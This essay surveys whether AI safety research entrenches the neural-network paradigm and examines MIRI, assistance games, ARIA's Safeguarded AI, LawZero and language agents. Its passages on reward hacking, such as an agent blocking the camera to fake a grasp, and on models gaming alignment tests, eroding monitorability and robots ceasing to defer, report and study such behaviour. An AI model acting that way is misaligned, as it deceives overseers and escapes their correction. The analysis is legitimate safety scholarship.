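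The claims about progress have held up well so far. AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis by November 2026, and *Why I support prosaic alignment* (Halberstadt 2026) points out that the AI was aligned using only prosaic methods.

The claim about alternatives is harder to assess, as one of Shah and colleagues' own examples shows. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, beat an older design at recognising images only when researchers pretrained them on far more than the million images in ImageNet, then a standard collection. A comparison on ImageNet alone would have wrongly favoured the older design. An alternative paradigm could likewise look poor because nobody has tried it at scale. The lack of a visible competitor is good evidence about what companies will do next, but much weaker evidence about which approach is best.

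### Planning on the assumption

The claims about first-mover advantage and weak incentives describe lock-in fairly exactly, including investments that are hard to undo and skills that fit the existing equipment. Shah and colleagues use these claims to predict what will happen, which is legitimate, but whether a technique persists through merit or sunk costs matters to someone deciding what to fund, even though it makes no difference to a forecast. The last two claims are also connected, because if hardly anyone invests in alternatives, few of them will mature, so their immaturity isn't independent evidence against them.

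Shah and colleagues acknowledge the counterargument that if frontier AI keeps needing exponentially more computation, and therefore more capital, cheaper alternatives will become more attractive. The cost of training frontier systems grew about 2.4-fold a year from 2016 to 2024, and five more years at that rate would multiply it by about 80. Shah and colleagues still expect the current paradigm to attract the vast majority of research investment.

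They are probably right, partly because paying for better neural network algorithms is a safer way for investors to make AI cheaper. If the computation needed for a given level of performance keeps halving every eight months, it will fall about 180-fold in five years, without anyone having to replace hardware or retrain staff. Rising costs could easily lead to more efficient neural networks rather than a new paradigm.

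An influential agenda that assumes the current paradigm will continue might help to make that true. One of the main techniques Shah and colleagues propose is amplified oversight, in which AI systems help people judge whether another AI system's actions are good. They need those judgements as a training signal because they assume that future systems will learn. Researchers who become expert in such techniques add a little to the expertise that favours the current paradigm. Shah and colleagues also hope their work will help build a consensus on standards and best practices, which could affect companies that build other kinds of AI.

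A forecast is self-fulfilling only if somebody's decision depends on it. Companies presumably don't consult safety agendas before they order chips, and spending on safety research is tiny compared with theirs. The agendas might well influence a student choosing a thesis topic or a funder drafting a call for proposals. Assuming that industry will keep scaling neural networks therefore probably has little effect on whether it does, but it could noticeably reduce the number of safety-minded people who try anything else.

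The defence that others decide what gets built is quite convincing from a university professor, but less so from Google DeepMind, which builds some of the world's most capable models. Shane Legg, who co-wrote the agenda, is a co-founder of DeepMind. The company decides how it builds AI, even if members of its safety team have no say.

Shah and colleagues say that if progress stalled, much of their research would lose its relevance, but so would the dangers it addresses. If a new paradigm took over, many of their plans would no longer be appropriate, and they would "need to fundamentally reconsider" their approach. They have no reserve plan for this second case, which is more dangerous because a new kind of AI might become powerful before anyone had worked out how to make it safe. That risk is the strongest reason to do some early safety work on alternatives, even for someone who thinks a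 new paradigm is unlikely to take over.

### Safety researchers and the rise of language models

Another problem for this defence is that safety researchers helped to build the systems they now say they have to study. Richard Ngo, who worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, argues in *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (2026) that alignment researchers played a major role in bringing prosaic AGI closer. He agrees, however, that events have vindicated Christiano's expectations about it.

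At OpenAI, Dario Amodei pushed to scale up the company's first language model, GPT-1, into GPT-2 and then GPT-3, partly on the grounds that alignment research needed stronger models. Later, several safety-minded researchers joined WebGPT, a project that let a model browse the internet. The safety argument for it was that a model would be more honest if it could look things up. As Ngo understands it, ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code.

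DeepMind is the more telling case because its leaders expected, around 2018, that AGI would need some kind of body. Its researchers trained agents to control characters in virtual worlds, and the company paid relatively little attention to GPT-1 or GPT-2. Then Geoffrey Irving moved to DeepMind from OpenAI's RLHF team and argued that language was enough. In 2020, Irving and Jack Rae started work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. Irving then led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF.

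Ngo saw some of this firsthand and draws on two recent books for other parts, but he infers much of what he writes about people's motives. His evidence is also less relevant to entrenchment than it first appears. The agents in DeepMind's virtual worlds learned by imitation and reinforcement, so Irving moved the company from one branch of the current paradigm to another, and nobody in the story gave up a symbolic system for a neural network. Safety researchers seem to have influenced which neural networks companies built, and how soon, but this doesn't show that they kept a rival paradigm from developing.

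Ngo makes a more general criticism of what he calls "jumping down the slippery slope", which readers discuss under his earlier post, *What just happened? A retrospective of AI alignment* (2026). In this pattern, people consider an outcome so inevitable that it hardly matters whether they contribute to it, and they end up contributing enough to bring it about faster. He also thinks the field sacrificed clear thinking about AGI to conform to machine learning's concepts, according to a passage quoted in *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* (2026).

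One reader asked what baseline Ngo was using, since AI might have advanced just as fast if nobody had publicly worked on alignment. Another suspected that making AI more capable was much easier than aligning it, in which case there may have been no better course.

These are fair objections, but Ngo answers the most common excuse, that someone else would have done the same work. He says that the main candidates for "someone else" were also researchers nominally motivated by alignment, and they used the same excuse. Each could truthfully say that stopping alone would change very little, even if all of them stopping would have changed a lot. Christiano seems to take everyone else's behaviour as given in his low estimate of how much ChatGPT sped up AI. But these researchers may not have been able to stop together, because they worked at competing companies and would have had to agree to it before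 anyone knew how well language models would work. GPT-1 was also mainly the project of Alec Radford and Ilya Sutskever, whom Ngo does not present as acting for the sake of alignment.

### Learning from systems that exist

Defenders also argue that safety research makes progress mainly through experiments, and that researchers can't experiment on a kind of AI that doesn't exist yet. Shah and colleagues assume that AI will not suddenly become far more capable as long as computation and research effort grow gradually. If so, researchers can test a safety method on each generation of models and correct their mistakes before the next.

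In 2026, people on an online forum argued about how much this work contributes to the eventual goal. In *PSA* (2026), two safety researchers claimed that almost nobody was working directly on how to align superintelligent AI. The exceptions they listed were the Alignment Research Center (a theory group that Christiano heads), probably a newly announced organisation called Sequent, parts of Google DeepMind, and some scattered individuals. They later called their title "unnecessarily provocative" and said that they weren't very confident about where to draw the line. One commenter put the number doing direct alignment work at "a few hundred people" by also counting those who work on supervising current models or making them more honest. The two sides mostly agreed about who was doing what, but disagreed about whether making today's models behave better is a step towards aligning much more powerful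 ones.

One participant thought theoretical alignment was in a slump because it was hard to see how it fitted with language models. People had once assumed that AGI would require deep insight into intelligence, but companies got there by trial and error. This participant expected safety to develop the same way, through narrow questions such as whether a model's written reasoning reveals that it is misbehaving. Another participant replied that the Alignment Research Center's theory does fit language models, since the plan is to apply it to them.

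A third claimed that almost every science since the eighteenth century began with trial and error. Others offered counterexamples. Einstein worked out general relativity largely from principles, and physicists confirmed most of it afterwards. The builders of the first nuclear reactors knew that a chain reaction would grow exponentially once each fission caused, on average, more than one other. They still needed experiments, because they couldn't calculate from first principles when a particular pile of uranium would reach that point. The examples suggest that experiments are usually indispensable, but that theory is most valuable when a serious mistake could leave no chance to try again.

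Sceptics reply that feedback from current models misleads, because some of the easiest safety methods work only while models are weak. For example, training on human judgements goes well when people can often check a model's answers, and the good results encourage more training of this kind. The method may then fail once the model can produce errors that people don't notice. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's view that superintelligence built with anything like current methods should be expected to cause human extinction. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) considers most existing models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones.

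This reply is about how powerful the test systems are and has little to do with the technique used to build them. A weak symbolic system could also mislead researchers about a powerful one. The reply supports more theory or slower development at least as well as it supports alternative paradigms. Whether findings about neural networks would hold for another kind of AI is a separate question.

Halberstadt accepts that prosaic methods probably won't work on superintelligence, but defends them because he thinks they only need to keep AI systems reasonably trustworthy until those systems can solve the theoretical problem themselves. Since AI can already solve problems that defeated great mathematicians for decades, he thinks this might take only a couple more generations of models. Theorists could help by breaking alignment into mathematical questions for the AI to work on.

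One commenter asked whether the argument would still hold if prosaic alignment already consisted of superficial tricks that fail in unfamiliar situations. Halberstadt replied that the argument would fail only if all techniques were equally bad, which he thinks is blatantly false. He thinks even an improvement from 90 to 99 per cent is worth having. But his plan also requires people to recognise a correct solution when an AI system offers one. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis can be checked line by line, whereas a proposed solution to alignment also depends on assumptions about how real systems behave.

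Christiano's current position is similar but gloomier. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026), he gave roughly a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. He thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control it, and hopes AI systems will work out a solution along the way. If he is right about the timing, no alternative paradigm could be ready, and researchers have little choice but to study neural networks. But he also wants laboratories to pause further algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. A long enough pause would give other approaches time to develop, which would weaken his original case for concentrating on neural networks. Christiano recently joined OpenAI's board, so he has some say in what the company builds.

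## The view that safety concerns keep other approaches alive

Some people argue that safety concerns work against entrenchment, because alternatives would get even less money if nobody worried about safety. Companies have little commercial reason to invest in alternatives while scaling pays off, but distrust of neural networks gives philanthropists and governments a reason. Consistent with this, only 3 per cent of the leading laboratories' safety papers concerned safety by design, and *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* warns that the approach may progress slowly without outside funding.

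### Agent foundations

MIRI has spent the longest looking for alternatives to neural networks for the sake of safety. Its researchers doubted that anyone could make a powerful AI system safe without understanding how it reasons, and existing theory left out much of what a real reasoner has to do. For example, standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, including every digit of pi. If a real reasoner hasn't computed a digit, it has to settle for a one-in-ten chance that the digit is 7.

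In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published a way to assign such probabilities, called logical induction. It works like a betting market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true, and the share's price is the reasoner's probability for the statement. Simple programs trade these shares, and the algorithm sets each day's prices so that no reasonably fast trader can make unlimited profits while risking a limited loss. If shares in "this digit is a 7" kept selling at 20 cents, a trader could get rich by selling them, so the price has to move towards 10 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that this kind of reasoning is possible, but the algorithm is far too slow to use.

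Around 2017, MIRI also began trying to develop a kind of AI that people could understand and align more easily than a neural network. Its staff expected to fail but thought the possible benefit justified the attempt. They kept most results private to avoid helping others build dangerous AI. In late 2020 MIRI announced that the work had largely failed, and in 2024 it made policy and public communication its priorities. Private donors funded the research, as did Open Philanthropy, which granted MIRI $7.7 million in 2020.

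MIRI's search for a real alternative to the dominant paradigm is the clearest case of people funding such work because of safety concerns. The search failed, but it is hard to learn much from the failure because outsiders can't see what MIRI tried.

### Assistance games

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wants to replace the fixed objectives that AI systems pursue. In the assistance games he proposes, the system tries to satisfy a person's preferences without knowing exactly what they are.

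Russell and three Berkeley colleagues, led by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, published the basic model in 2016. It is a game with two players, a human and a robot. At each step the world is in some state *s*, the human takes an action *h* and the robot takes an action *a*. Together these determine the probabilities of the next state. Both players then receive the same reward,

*r*(*s*, *h*, *a*; *θ*),

where *θ* stands for the human's preferences. The human knows *θ*, but the robot starts with only a probability distribution over its possible values. Both players try to maximise the expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. The robot therefore has a reason to watch the human and ask questions. The human has a reason to teach, for instance by doing a task in an inefficient way that makes the goal more obvious.

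The model can also give the robot a reason to let people switch it off. Suppose an action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. If the robot acts at once, the expected value is 2, and if it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it instead proposes the action and waits, a human who knows whether the action is good will stop the robot only when the action is bad. Waiting therefore has an expected value of 6, because the robot gets 10 with a probability of 0.6 and otherwise 0. In general, if the action's unknown value is *U*, waiting is worth the expected value of max(*U*, 0), which is never less than the expected value of acting at once or of switching off.

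This result depends on the human's judgement and the robot's uncertainty. If the human makes the wrong decision 40 per cent of the time, waiting is worth only 2, the same as acting without permission. A robot that is certain its action is good gains nothing by waiting. MIRI researchers have argued that the safety is temporary, because a robot that had learned all it could from people would stop deferring to them, even if it was still slightly wrong about their preferences.

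Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2016 with about $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy. For years, researchers could solve assistance games only in very simple settings, because the robot has to keep track of so many possible goals. In 2025 Cassidy Laidlaw, Russell and colleagues trained an assistant that helps people build houses in the video game Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. People needed fewer actions to finish a house with its help. The assistant combined neural networks with search, so it falls within the current paradigm. Assistance games define what a system should pursue, but engineers can choose the technique.

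### Guaranteed Safe AI and the Safeguarded AI programme

Another group of researchers would leave the AI system largely as it is and demand a proof about its behaviour. David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Russell and colleagues set out this approach in "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" (2024). If engineers wanted to use it for an AI system that controls a power grid, they would take three steps:

1. They write a world model, a mathematical description of how the controller's actions affect the grid, including uncertainty about things like demand and the weather.
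2. They write a specification of which outcomes are acceptable. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, gives the example of an upper limit on the probability of harm, relative to doing nothing.
3. They run a verifier, a program that checks a proof that the controller meets the specification if the world model is right. They deploy the controller only if the proof passes. They may also add a monitor, which hands control to a simpler backup system if something goes wrong.

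The proof doesn't have to follow every possible course of events. Suppose a system's state is a number *x* that halves at every step. The quantity *x*² is positive everywhere except at zero and falls to a quarter of its value at each step, so the system must approach zero. Such a quantity is called a certificate. Nobody could write one by hand for a complicated system, but a neural network can learn one, and checking it is much easier than finding it.

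The most prominent attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body. The programme began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. It fits the claim about motives well. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, existing safety techniques had serious limitations, and very little research had gone into approaches that offer quantitative guarantees.

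Under the original plan, one group of researchers would develop the mathematical tools and another would spend £18 million adapting AI models to use them. Others would apply the results to areas such as energy and supply chains. Dalrymple, who ran the programme, hoped that successful demonstrations would persuade governments to let powerful AI act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the work on AI models, shortly before applications were due to close. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple wrote that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought ordinary models would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway, and that ARIA would probably have chosen none of the applicants. ARIA moved the £18 million to the mathematical tools. It later dropped a planned second round of projects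 on physical infrastructure and turned to cybersecurity, where it is now spending £22 million on eight projects. Their targets range from containing AI agents to securing code on millions of Android devices. Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple, also thinks that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely.

Even the cancelled work would not have produced a rival to neural networks. Under the call for proposals, as reposted by fundsforNGOs, a team would have copied and fine-tuned mainstream frontier models. Dalrymple also hopes that AI companies will use ARIA's free tools to train their next models in formal reasoning, and calls this a "win-win". It may well be, but a programme inspired by distrust of current AI would then have helped to improve it.

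### Scientist AI and LawZero

Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, founded the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to develop what he calls Scientist AI. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) argues that the usual training can give a system goals nobody asked for. A system might pick up human drives from the text it learns to imitate, or learn to seek people's approval by flattery or deception. LawZero instead wants to train a predictor that estimates how likely things are and has no preference about what happens.

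The design has two main features. First, the predictor learns to distinguish "someone claimed that X" from "X is true". If the training data contain a post saying that the earth is flat, the predictor has to explain why someone would write that rather than produce similar text. Second, LawZero rewards the predictor only for how well its hypotheses explain the data, never for the consequences of its answers. If an AI system publicly predicted that a bank would fail, the prediction might start a run on the bank and so come true. A system rewarded for such successes could learn to cause events instead of foreseeing them.

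LawZero argues mathematically that a predictor could do serious harm only by being dishonest in a coordinated way across many answers. Training does not encourage this and penalises the inaccuracy it would involve. LawZero concludes that, under certain assumptions, the chance of training a dangerous predictor is extremely small. It acknowledges that the argument does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or agents built on top of the predictor. These exceptions matter a lot because people want AI that does things for them, and LawZero is now researching agents itself.

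A predictor with no goals could still be useful as a guardrail. It would estimate the probability that another AI system's proposed action will cause harm and block the action if that probability is too high, as SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025) describes. LawZero's vice-president, Catherine Saine, says in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) that the organisation wants to attach its guardrail to existing models first and may eventually build a new model. LawZero had about 40 staff in July 2026. It plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, so its safety argument has had little practical testing.

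Safety donors helped fund LawZero's launch. Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025) lists Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute, Schmidt Sciences and the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn among the sources of its first $30 million or so. The chipmaker Nvidia later donated computing resources, which LawZero (2026) plans to use to train and evaluate core components of Scientist AI at scale.

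Much larger sums came in September 2026, when Canada and Germany promised LawZero up to C$300 million. The governments also had motives other than safety. In *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026), Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, praises LawZero for strengthening the country's "sovereign AI capacity", and part of the money will pay for computing infrastructure in Canada. The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) reports that the two governments discussed working with LawZero in February, when they launched an alliance to reduce their dependence on foreign technology. LawZero might not exist without the safety donors, but its growth may now depend as much on concern about American companies as on concern about neural networks.

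### Smaller grants

Most support for unusual approaches is far smaller. The Future of Life Institute's *Paradigms of Artificial General Intelligence and Their Associated Risks* (2023) describes a grant of $220,000 to José Hernández-Orallo, whose work on AI paradigms was discussed earlier. That is enough to pay researchers to compare paradigms, but not to build one. The project compares the risks of many approaches, including reinforcement learning, cognitive architectures and brain-inspired AI. It also examines whether a general system of limited ability is safer than a narrower but more capable one.

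The Corrigibility Research Fund, which the MIRI researcher Max Harms started in 2026, is smaller still. Corrigibility is a disposition to accept correction, which for Harms includes pointing out one's own flaws and preferring straightforward plans. In *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (2026), Harms justifies the fund by saying that nearly all safety funding goes to a few other areas, such as model evaluations. *Corrigibility Research Fund grantees round 1* (Harms, 2026) reports that the fund gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants, who together had asked for about $2.5 million. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates that Coefficient Giving will give about $1 billion to AI safety in 2026, more than 7,000 times as much.

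At least five of the eight projects, with about 60 per cent of the money, involve training or testing language models. One recipient will fine-tune a model to be corrigible above all else, and another will look for a representation of corrigibility inside a model. Two others are mainly theoretical, including an attempt to define corrigibility mathematically. But Harms writes in *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications* (2026) that he is reluctant to pay for research that a company like Anthropic would be eager to hire someone to do. He also regrets that almost nobody proposed philosophical work or mathematical formalisation. A sympathetic funder evidently can't do much for an approach that few people apply to work on.

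### Replacing neural networks or building on them

Of the four larger programmes, only MIRI's clearly set out to find an alternative paradigm, and MIRI gave up. Russell's theory is compatible with any technique, but its most impressive application uses neural networks. ARIA is building a layer of mathematics around AI systems, and it expects large numbers of AI agents to do most of the work. LawZero's predictor would have a different objective from a language model's. The plans to train it at scale suggest that it too will be mainly a neural network, so LawZero's success would change what people train neural networks to do.

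Safety funding nevertheless supports skills that the AI industry mostly neglects. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists work at the University of Kent on the mathematics of probabilistic programs, which has little to do with improving chatbots. Such work could make it easier to change paradigms later, because some of the necessary experts would already exist. This effect is hard to measure, but it is probably the best argument for the view that safety concerns help keep other approaches alive.

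There are also reasons besides safety to bet on a different approach. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of deep learning, thinks that language models are a poor route to human-level intelligence. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reports that investors including Nvidia and Samsung put $1.03 billion into his company before it was three months old. This is several times what Canada and Germany promised LawZero. The investment shows that dissatisfaction with language models can attract money for purely commercial reasons, but not that markets will support a different paradigm, because LeCun's designs also use neural networks.

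Whether these programmes have received enough money for a real trial depends on what they are trying to find out. A few mathematicians can make progress on agent foundations with a few million dollars a year, and £59 million is probably enough to learn whether AI can help to verify important software. Neither sum would pay for a test of how a new kind of AI performs at the scale of a leading language model. LawZero might soon be able to afford a modest version of that test, but it has not run one yet. The record so far is therefore only weak evidence against the alternatives, and it provides little evidence in their favour.

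### What cheaper proofs change

Proofs have become much easier to produce since ARIA designed its programme. In 2026 AI systems produced computer-checked proofs of results that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades. This weakens a traditional objection to formal methods, that they take too much work. In a project run by the US defence research agency DARPA, verified software withstood sustained attacks by security experts, even on a helicopter. That software included seL4, the small core of an operating system. But verifying seL4, which had fewer than 10,000 lines of code, took about 20 person-years, and Ammann points out that the effort of proof has historically scaled poorly with system size.

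Safety proofs are well suited to AI because people don't have to trust whoever found them. A small, well-tested program can check each step, whether the proof came from a mathematician or from an AI system with bad intentions. ARIA's Dalrymple adds that a proof checker is much harder to fool than ordinary software tests, because a proof has to cover all cases, not just the tested ones.

It is much less clear that AI has made it easier to decide what to prove. A mathematical conjecture usually comes with a short, exact statement that everyone accepts, but nobody has an equally exact statement of what makes a power grid safe. Someone has to decide which equipment faults and cyberattacks to include, what to assume about customers' behavior, and how much risk is acceptable. If the world model omits a way for a substation to fail, the proof will still be valid, but the controller may black out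 a city. Ammann accepts that as proofs multiply, confidence in them will rest on the specifications and assumptions, and that people will have to examine these carefully.

Making proofs easier to produce therefore helps most where the specification is relatively easy to write. Software and computer chips are good candidates because engineers designed them and can describe much of their behaviour exactly. ARIA's move into cybersecurity therefore makes sense. An AI system that gives medical advice or helps to run a company is much harder to specify, because its world model would have to describe people.

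AI could help write world models as well as proofs, and engineers could test the models against observations. But a world model that predicts ordinary events well may be wrong about the unusual things a powerful AI system could do. No simple program can check whether a specification captures what people want, so an untrustworthy AI that helped write one could leave a gap in it. Ammann acknowledges that the benefits of using AI in this work depend on how aligned and reliable the AI is.

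The systems that have made proofs so much easier to produce are products of the current paradigm. Formal verification therefore looks more like a way to make neural networks acceptable in more places than like a rival to them. If ARIA succeeds, companies will be able to use neural networks to control infrastructure and medical devices with much less human supervision than they need now.

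## The view that a familiar paradigm is safer than a new one

Critics of safety agendas treat entrenchment as harmful, and most defenders reply that safety research doesn't cause it. One could also argue that some entrenchment would be good. Researchers have spent years learning how language models go wrong. These models do much of their reasoning in words, so people can read at least some of it. A new paradigm would probably lack both advantages, so keeping the present one dominant for longer may make AI somewhat safer.

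### Arguments for staying with language models

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini made the fullest case for this view in 2023, in an essay for a competition run by Open Philanthropy. They favour language agents, which are programs that call a language model repeatedly and store their goals, beliefs and plans in files of ordinary English. One experiment put language agents in a simulated town called Smallville. An agent named Sam Moore started the day with the goal of running in a local election and spent it asking neighbours for votes, and anyone could read his plan to find out why.

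A reinforcement learning agent, by contrast, is trained to maximize whatever reward formula its makers wrote. Researchers who wanted an agent to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one rewarded it for raising the underside of the red brick, and it learned to flip the brick over instead of stacking it. Someone could simply tell a language agent to put the red brick on the blue one, and it would not count flipping the brick as success.

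Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini illustrated the possible gain with an estimate by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who had put the chance that AGI would escape human control and cause an existential catastrophe at about 10 per cent:

0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 0.1.

In order, these are the chances that safe AGI is much harder to build than unsafe AGI, that some systems then seek power, that they permanently disempower humanity, and that this is an existential catastrophe. If language agents cut each 0.4 to 0.04 and halve the 0.65, the risk falls to about 0.05 per cent. With more modest reductions, it falls to 1.9 per cent. The reductions are assumptions rather than measurements, but they are why Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini want researchers to concentrate on language agents instead of reinforcement learning agents.

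Christiano was more cautious. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, he called language agents an unusually safe way to build powerful AI, partly because they can reach a given level of ability with a weaker underlying model. But he hesitated to speed up their development as a way to improve safety, and he discouraged others from trying because he thought companies would make the same improvements anyway.

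The pseudonymous writer 307th argues in *307th's shortform* that the world got lucky with language models. They learned language and a great deal about human values long before they could have seized control of anything. They also need so much computation that only a few companies can compete, and those companies can't advance as fast as they might if a clever algorithm were enough. One reader mostly agreed but pointed out that neural networks are unusually opaque and that older, rule-based AI would be much easier to analyse.

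The reader's point matters because these arguments mainly favor AI that works in plain language, and favor neural networks only incidentally. The reinforcement learning agents that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini want to avoid are usually neural networks too, and a formally specified system could be easier to understand than any language model. A funder who accepts the arguments has a reason to avoid kinds of AI that are more opaque than language models, but hardly any reason to reject work on formally specified systems.

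### Readable reasoning in 2026

The advantage of readable reasoning is also weakening within the current paradigm. *o1 is a bad idea* warned early on about o1, a model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Earlier models processed the notes they wrote while reasoning much like any other text, so if the notes improved an answer, it was probably because of the reasoning in them. This is less certain when a company trains a model to write whatever notes lead to good answers.

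Some designs would reason in the network's internal numbers instead of words, which researchers call "neuralese". According to *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, such designs are at a heavy disadvantage when most of the computation goes into pretraining. Until recently, companies used about 100 times as much computation for pretraining as for the training that follows it, but they have since greatly increased the later training.

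In September 2026, Hashim relayed a report that OpenAI had given its Astra model a new architecture that could make its reasoning harder to follow (*What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said that this, if true, might be the worst development for AI safety so far. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute tracked the properties that help people catch a misbehaving AI agent, and found that many are weakening, some faster than they had expected (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026).

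Companies did all this without leaving the current paradigm, so preserving the paradigm would not preserve readable reasoning. Defending readability itself makes more sense. The legal scholar Winter (2026) does roughly this in *Suspicious Minds*, insisting that better capabilities must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise AI.

### The paradigmatic gap

The other advantage, years of accumulated knowledge, is a reason to keep a paradigm only if that knowledge would not carry over to the next one. In 2018, after a workshop organised by Open Philanthropy, Jon Gauthier argued that much of it might not carry over. Safety researchers often assumed that solutions for near-future AI would also help with far more powerful systems later. Gauthier thought a "paradigmatic gap" might separate the two. By a paradigm he meant the tools and procedures that engineers use, and he explicitly set aside Kuhn's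 grander sense of the word.

His example was the horse. New York in the 1890s had over 100,000 horses, and flies from their manure helped spread typhoid. The city couldn't grow without horses, so people set up businesses to cart away the manure and turn carcasses into glue. Then cars replaced horses, which ended the manure problem but brought exhaust fumes. Collisions were a danger in both eras, but cars needed different remedies, such as airbags, from those used for runaway horses. So a change of paradigm can remove a safety problem, or it can leave the problem and make the old solution useless.

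Gauthier listed assumptions of machine learning that might not last, including that developers train a system before deploying it, that the system chooses from a discrete set of actions, and that it learns through many small adjustments to its parameters. He suspected that most of the assumptions he listed would be obsolete within decades, though he admitted this was only an intuition.

Later that year Victoria Krakovna and Jan Leike, both then at DeepMind, went through the list at a conference in London. They scored each assumption from 1 to 10 on how much safety research relied on it and how likely it was to hold for general AI. They were much less worried than Gauthier. Safety research relied heavily on reinforcement learning, but they defined this broadly, as an agent receiving some reward signal from its environment, and would have been very surprised if general AI did not fit that definition.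 Much of the research was about choosing good objectives, which matters however a system learns. They thought discrete actions were the only assumption that was both important to the research and fairly likely not to hold.

They also thought that a careful engineer of the horse era could have done useful work on brakes, stop lights and seat belts, which would have suited both carriages and cars. Leike suggested imagining extremely fast horses, which would have led the engineer to think of roads without pedestrians. The engineer might also have worried needlessly about what high speeds do to the human body, but Krakovna considered some wasted worry acceptable for the sake of starting early.

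Eight years later, discrete actions have lasted better than Krakovna and Leike expected, because language models still pick each piece of text from a fixed list. But they also thought it would be easy to generalise beyond the split between training and deployment, which now looks optimistic. Oxford AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes how developers usually train a model, freeze it, evaluate it and release it. If a model kept learning from its users after release, then after a month the developer's test results would no longer describe the model in use.

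Many alignment techniques share a weakness, according to *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a keynote talk on systems that never stop learning. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues add in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* that memory features already let a system's behaviour change after release. How soon companies will go further is uncertain. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever saw the lack of continual learning as a major obstacle to general intelligence, while Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Continual learning could make many safety methods obsolete, yet it would not count as a new paradigm if the system were still a large neural network.

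### From reinforcement learning agents to language models

Safety research has already been through a change of this smaller kind. From about 2016 to 2019, most of its experiments were on reinforcement learning agents in games and simulated worlds. Researchers then turned to language models.

Several ideas carried over well to later systems. Researchers applied RLHF to simulated robots and later to chatbots. Christiano traces today's language agents to a scheme he described in 2016, in which a model solves hard problems by breaking them into easier steps.

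Reward hacking, where a system earns its reward without doing what people wanted, also carried over from earlier agents to language models. One agent that was supposed to grasp a ball instead learned to hold its arm between the ball and the camera, which made the human judges think it had succeeded. Language models trained on human approval similarly learn to give answers that users are likely to like.

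The worry about situations unlike the training data also persisted. Researchers trained agents to open chests in a world with many chests and few keys. When moved to a world with few chests and many keys, the agents kept collecting keys they had no use for. InstructGPT, an early language model that OpenAI had trained to give helpful answers to harmless questions, later explained how to steal without getting caught.

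Researchers also set aside other ideas, at least for a while. They had designed penalties for side effects and methods of safe exploration for agents that started out knowing nothing, not even that people don't want a robot to break their vases. Language models learn such things in pretraining. Finding the right formula for a goal also seemed less urgent. An agent in a boat-racing game once circled a lagoon, repeatedly hitting the same targets, because it was rewarded for hitting targets and not for finishing the race. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini pointed out that people could just tell a language agent to try to win the race.

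This problem returned when companies began using reinforcement learning to train language models on tasks that a program can grade, such as mathematics and coding, because the grading program is another formula that a model can exploit. A commenter on *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* had expected more of this training, but Christiano had thought that language agents could become as useful as people before anyone saw serious reward hacking. In September 2026, Cotra noted in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported slowing reinforcement learning after a wave of incidents with misaligned models. She added that outsiders can hardly tell whether training has made the models safer or has taught them to game the alignment tests.

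The return of reinforcement learning also undermines part of the case for language agents. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini assumed that the model inside an agent would not know that its words drove anyone's actions, and so had no reason to mislead, but companies now train models specifically to act as agents.

In this test, descriptions of problems transferred better than solutions did, with RLHF as the big exception. That is roughly what one would expect from Gauthier's horses. But the test was easy, because both kinds of system are neural networks and many of the same people studied them. Transfer to a symbolic system, or to one modelled on the brain, would probably be worse. Successful ideas are also easy to pick out in hindsight, and a proper count of the agendas from those years might show a lower rate of transfer.

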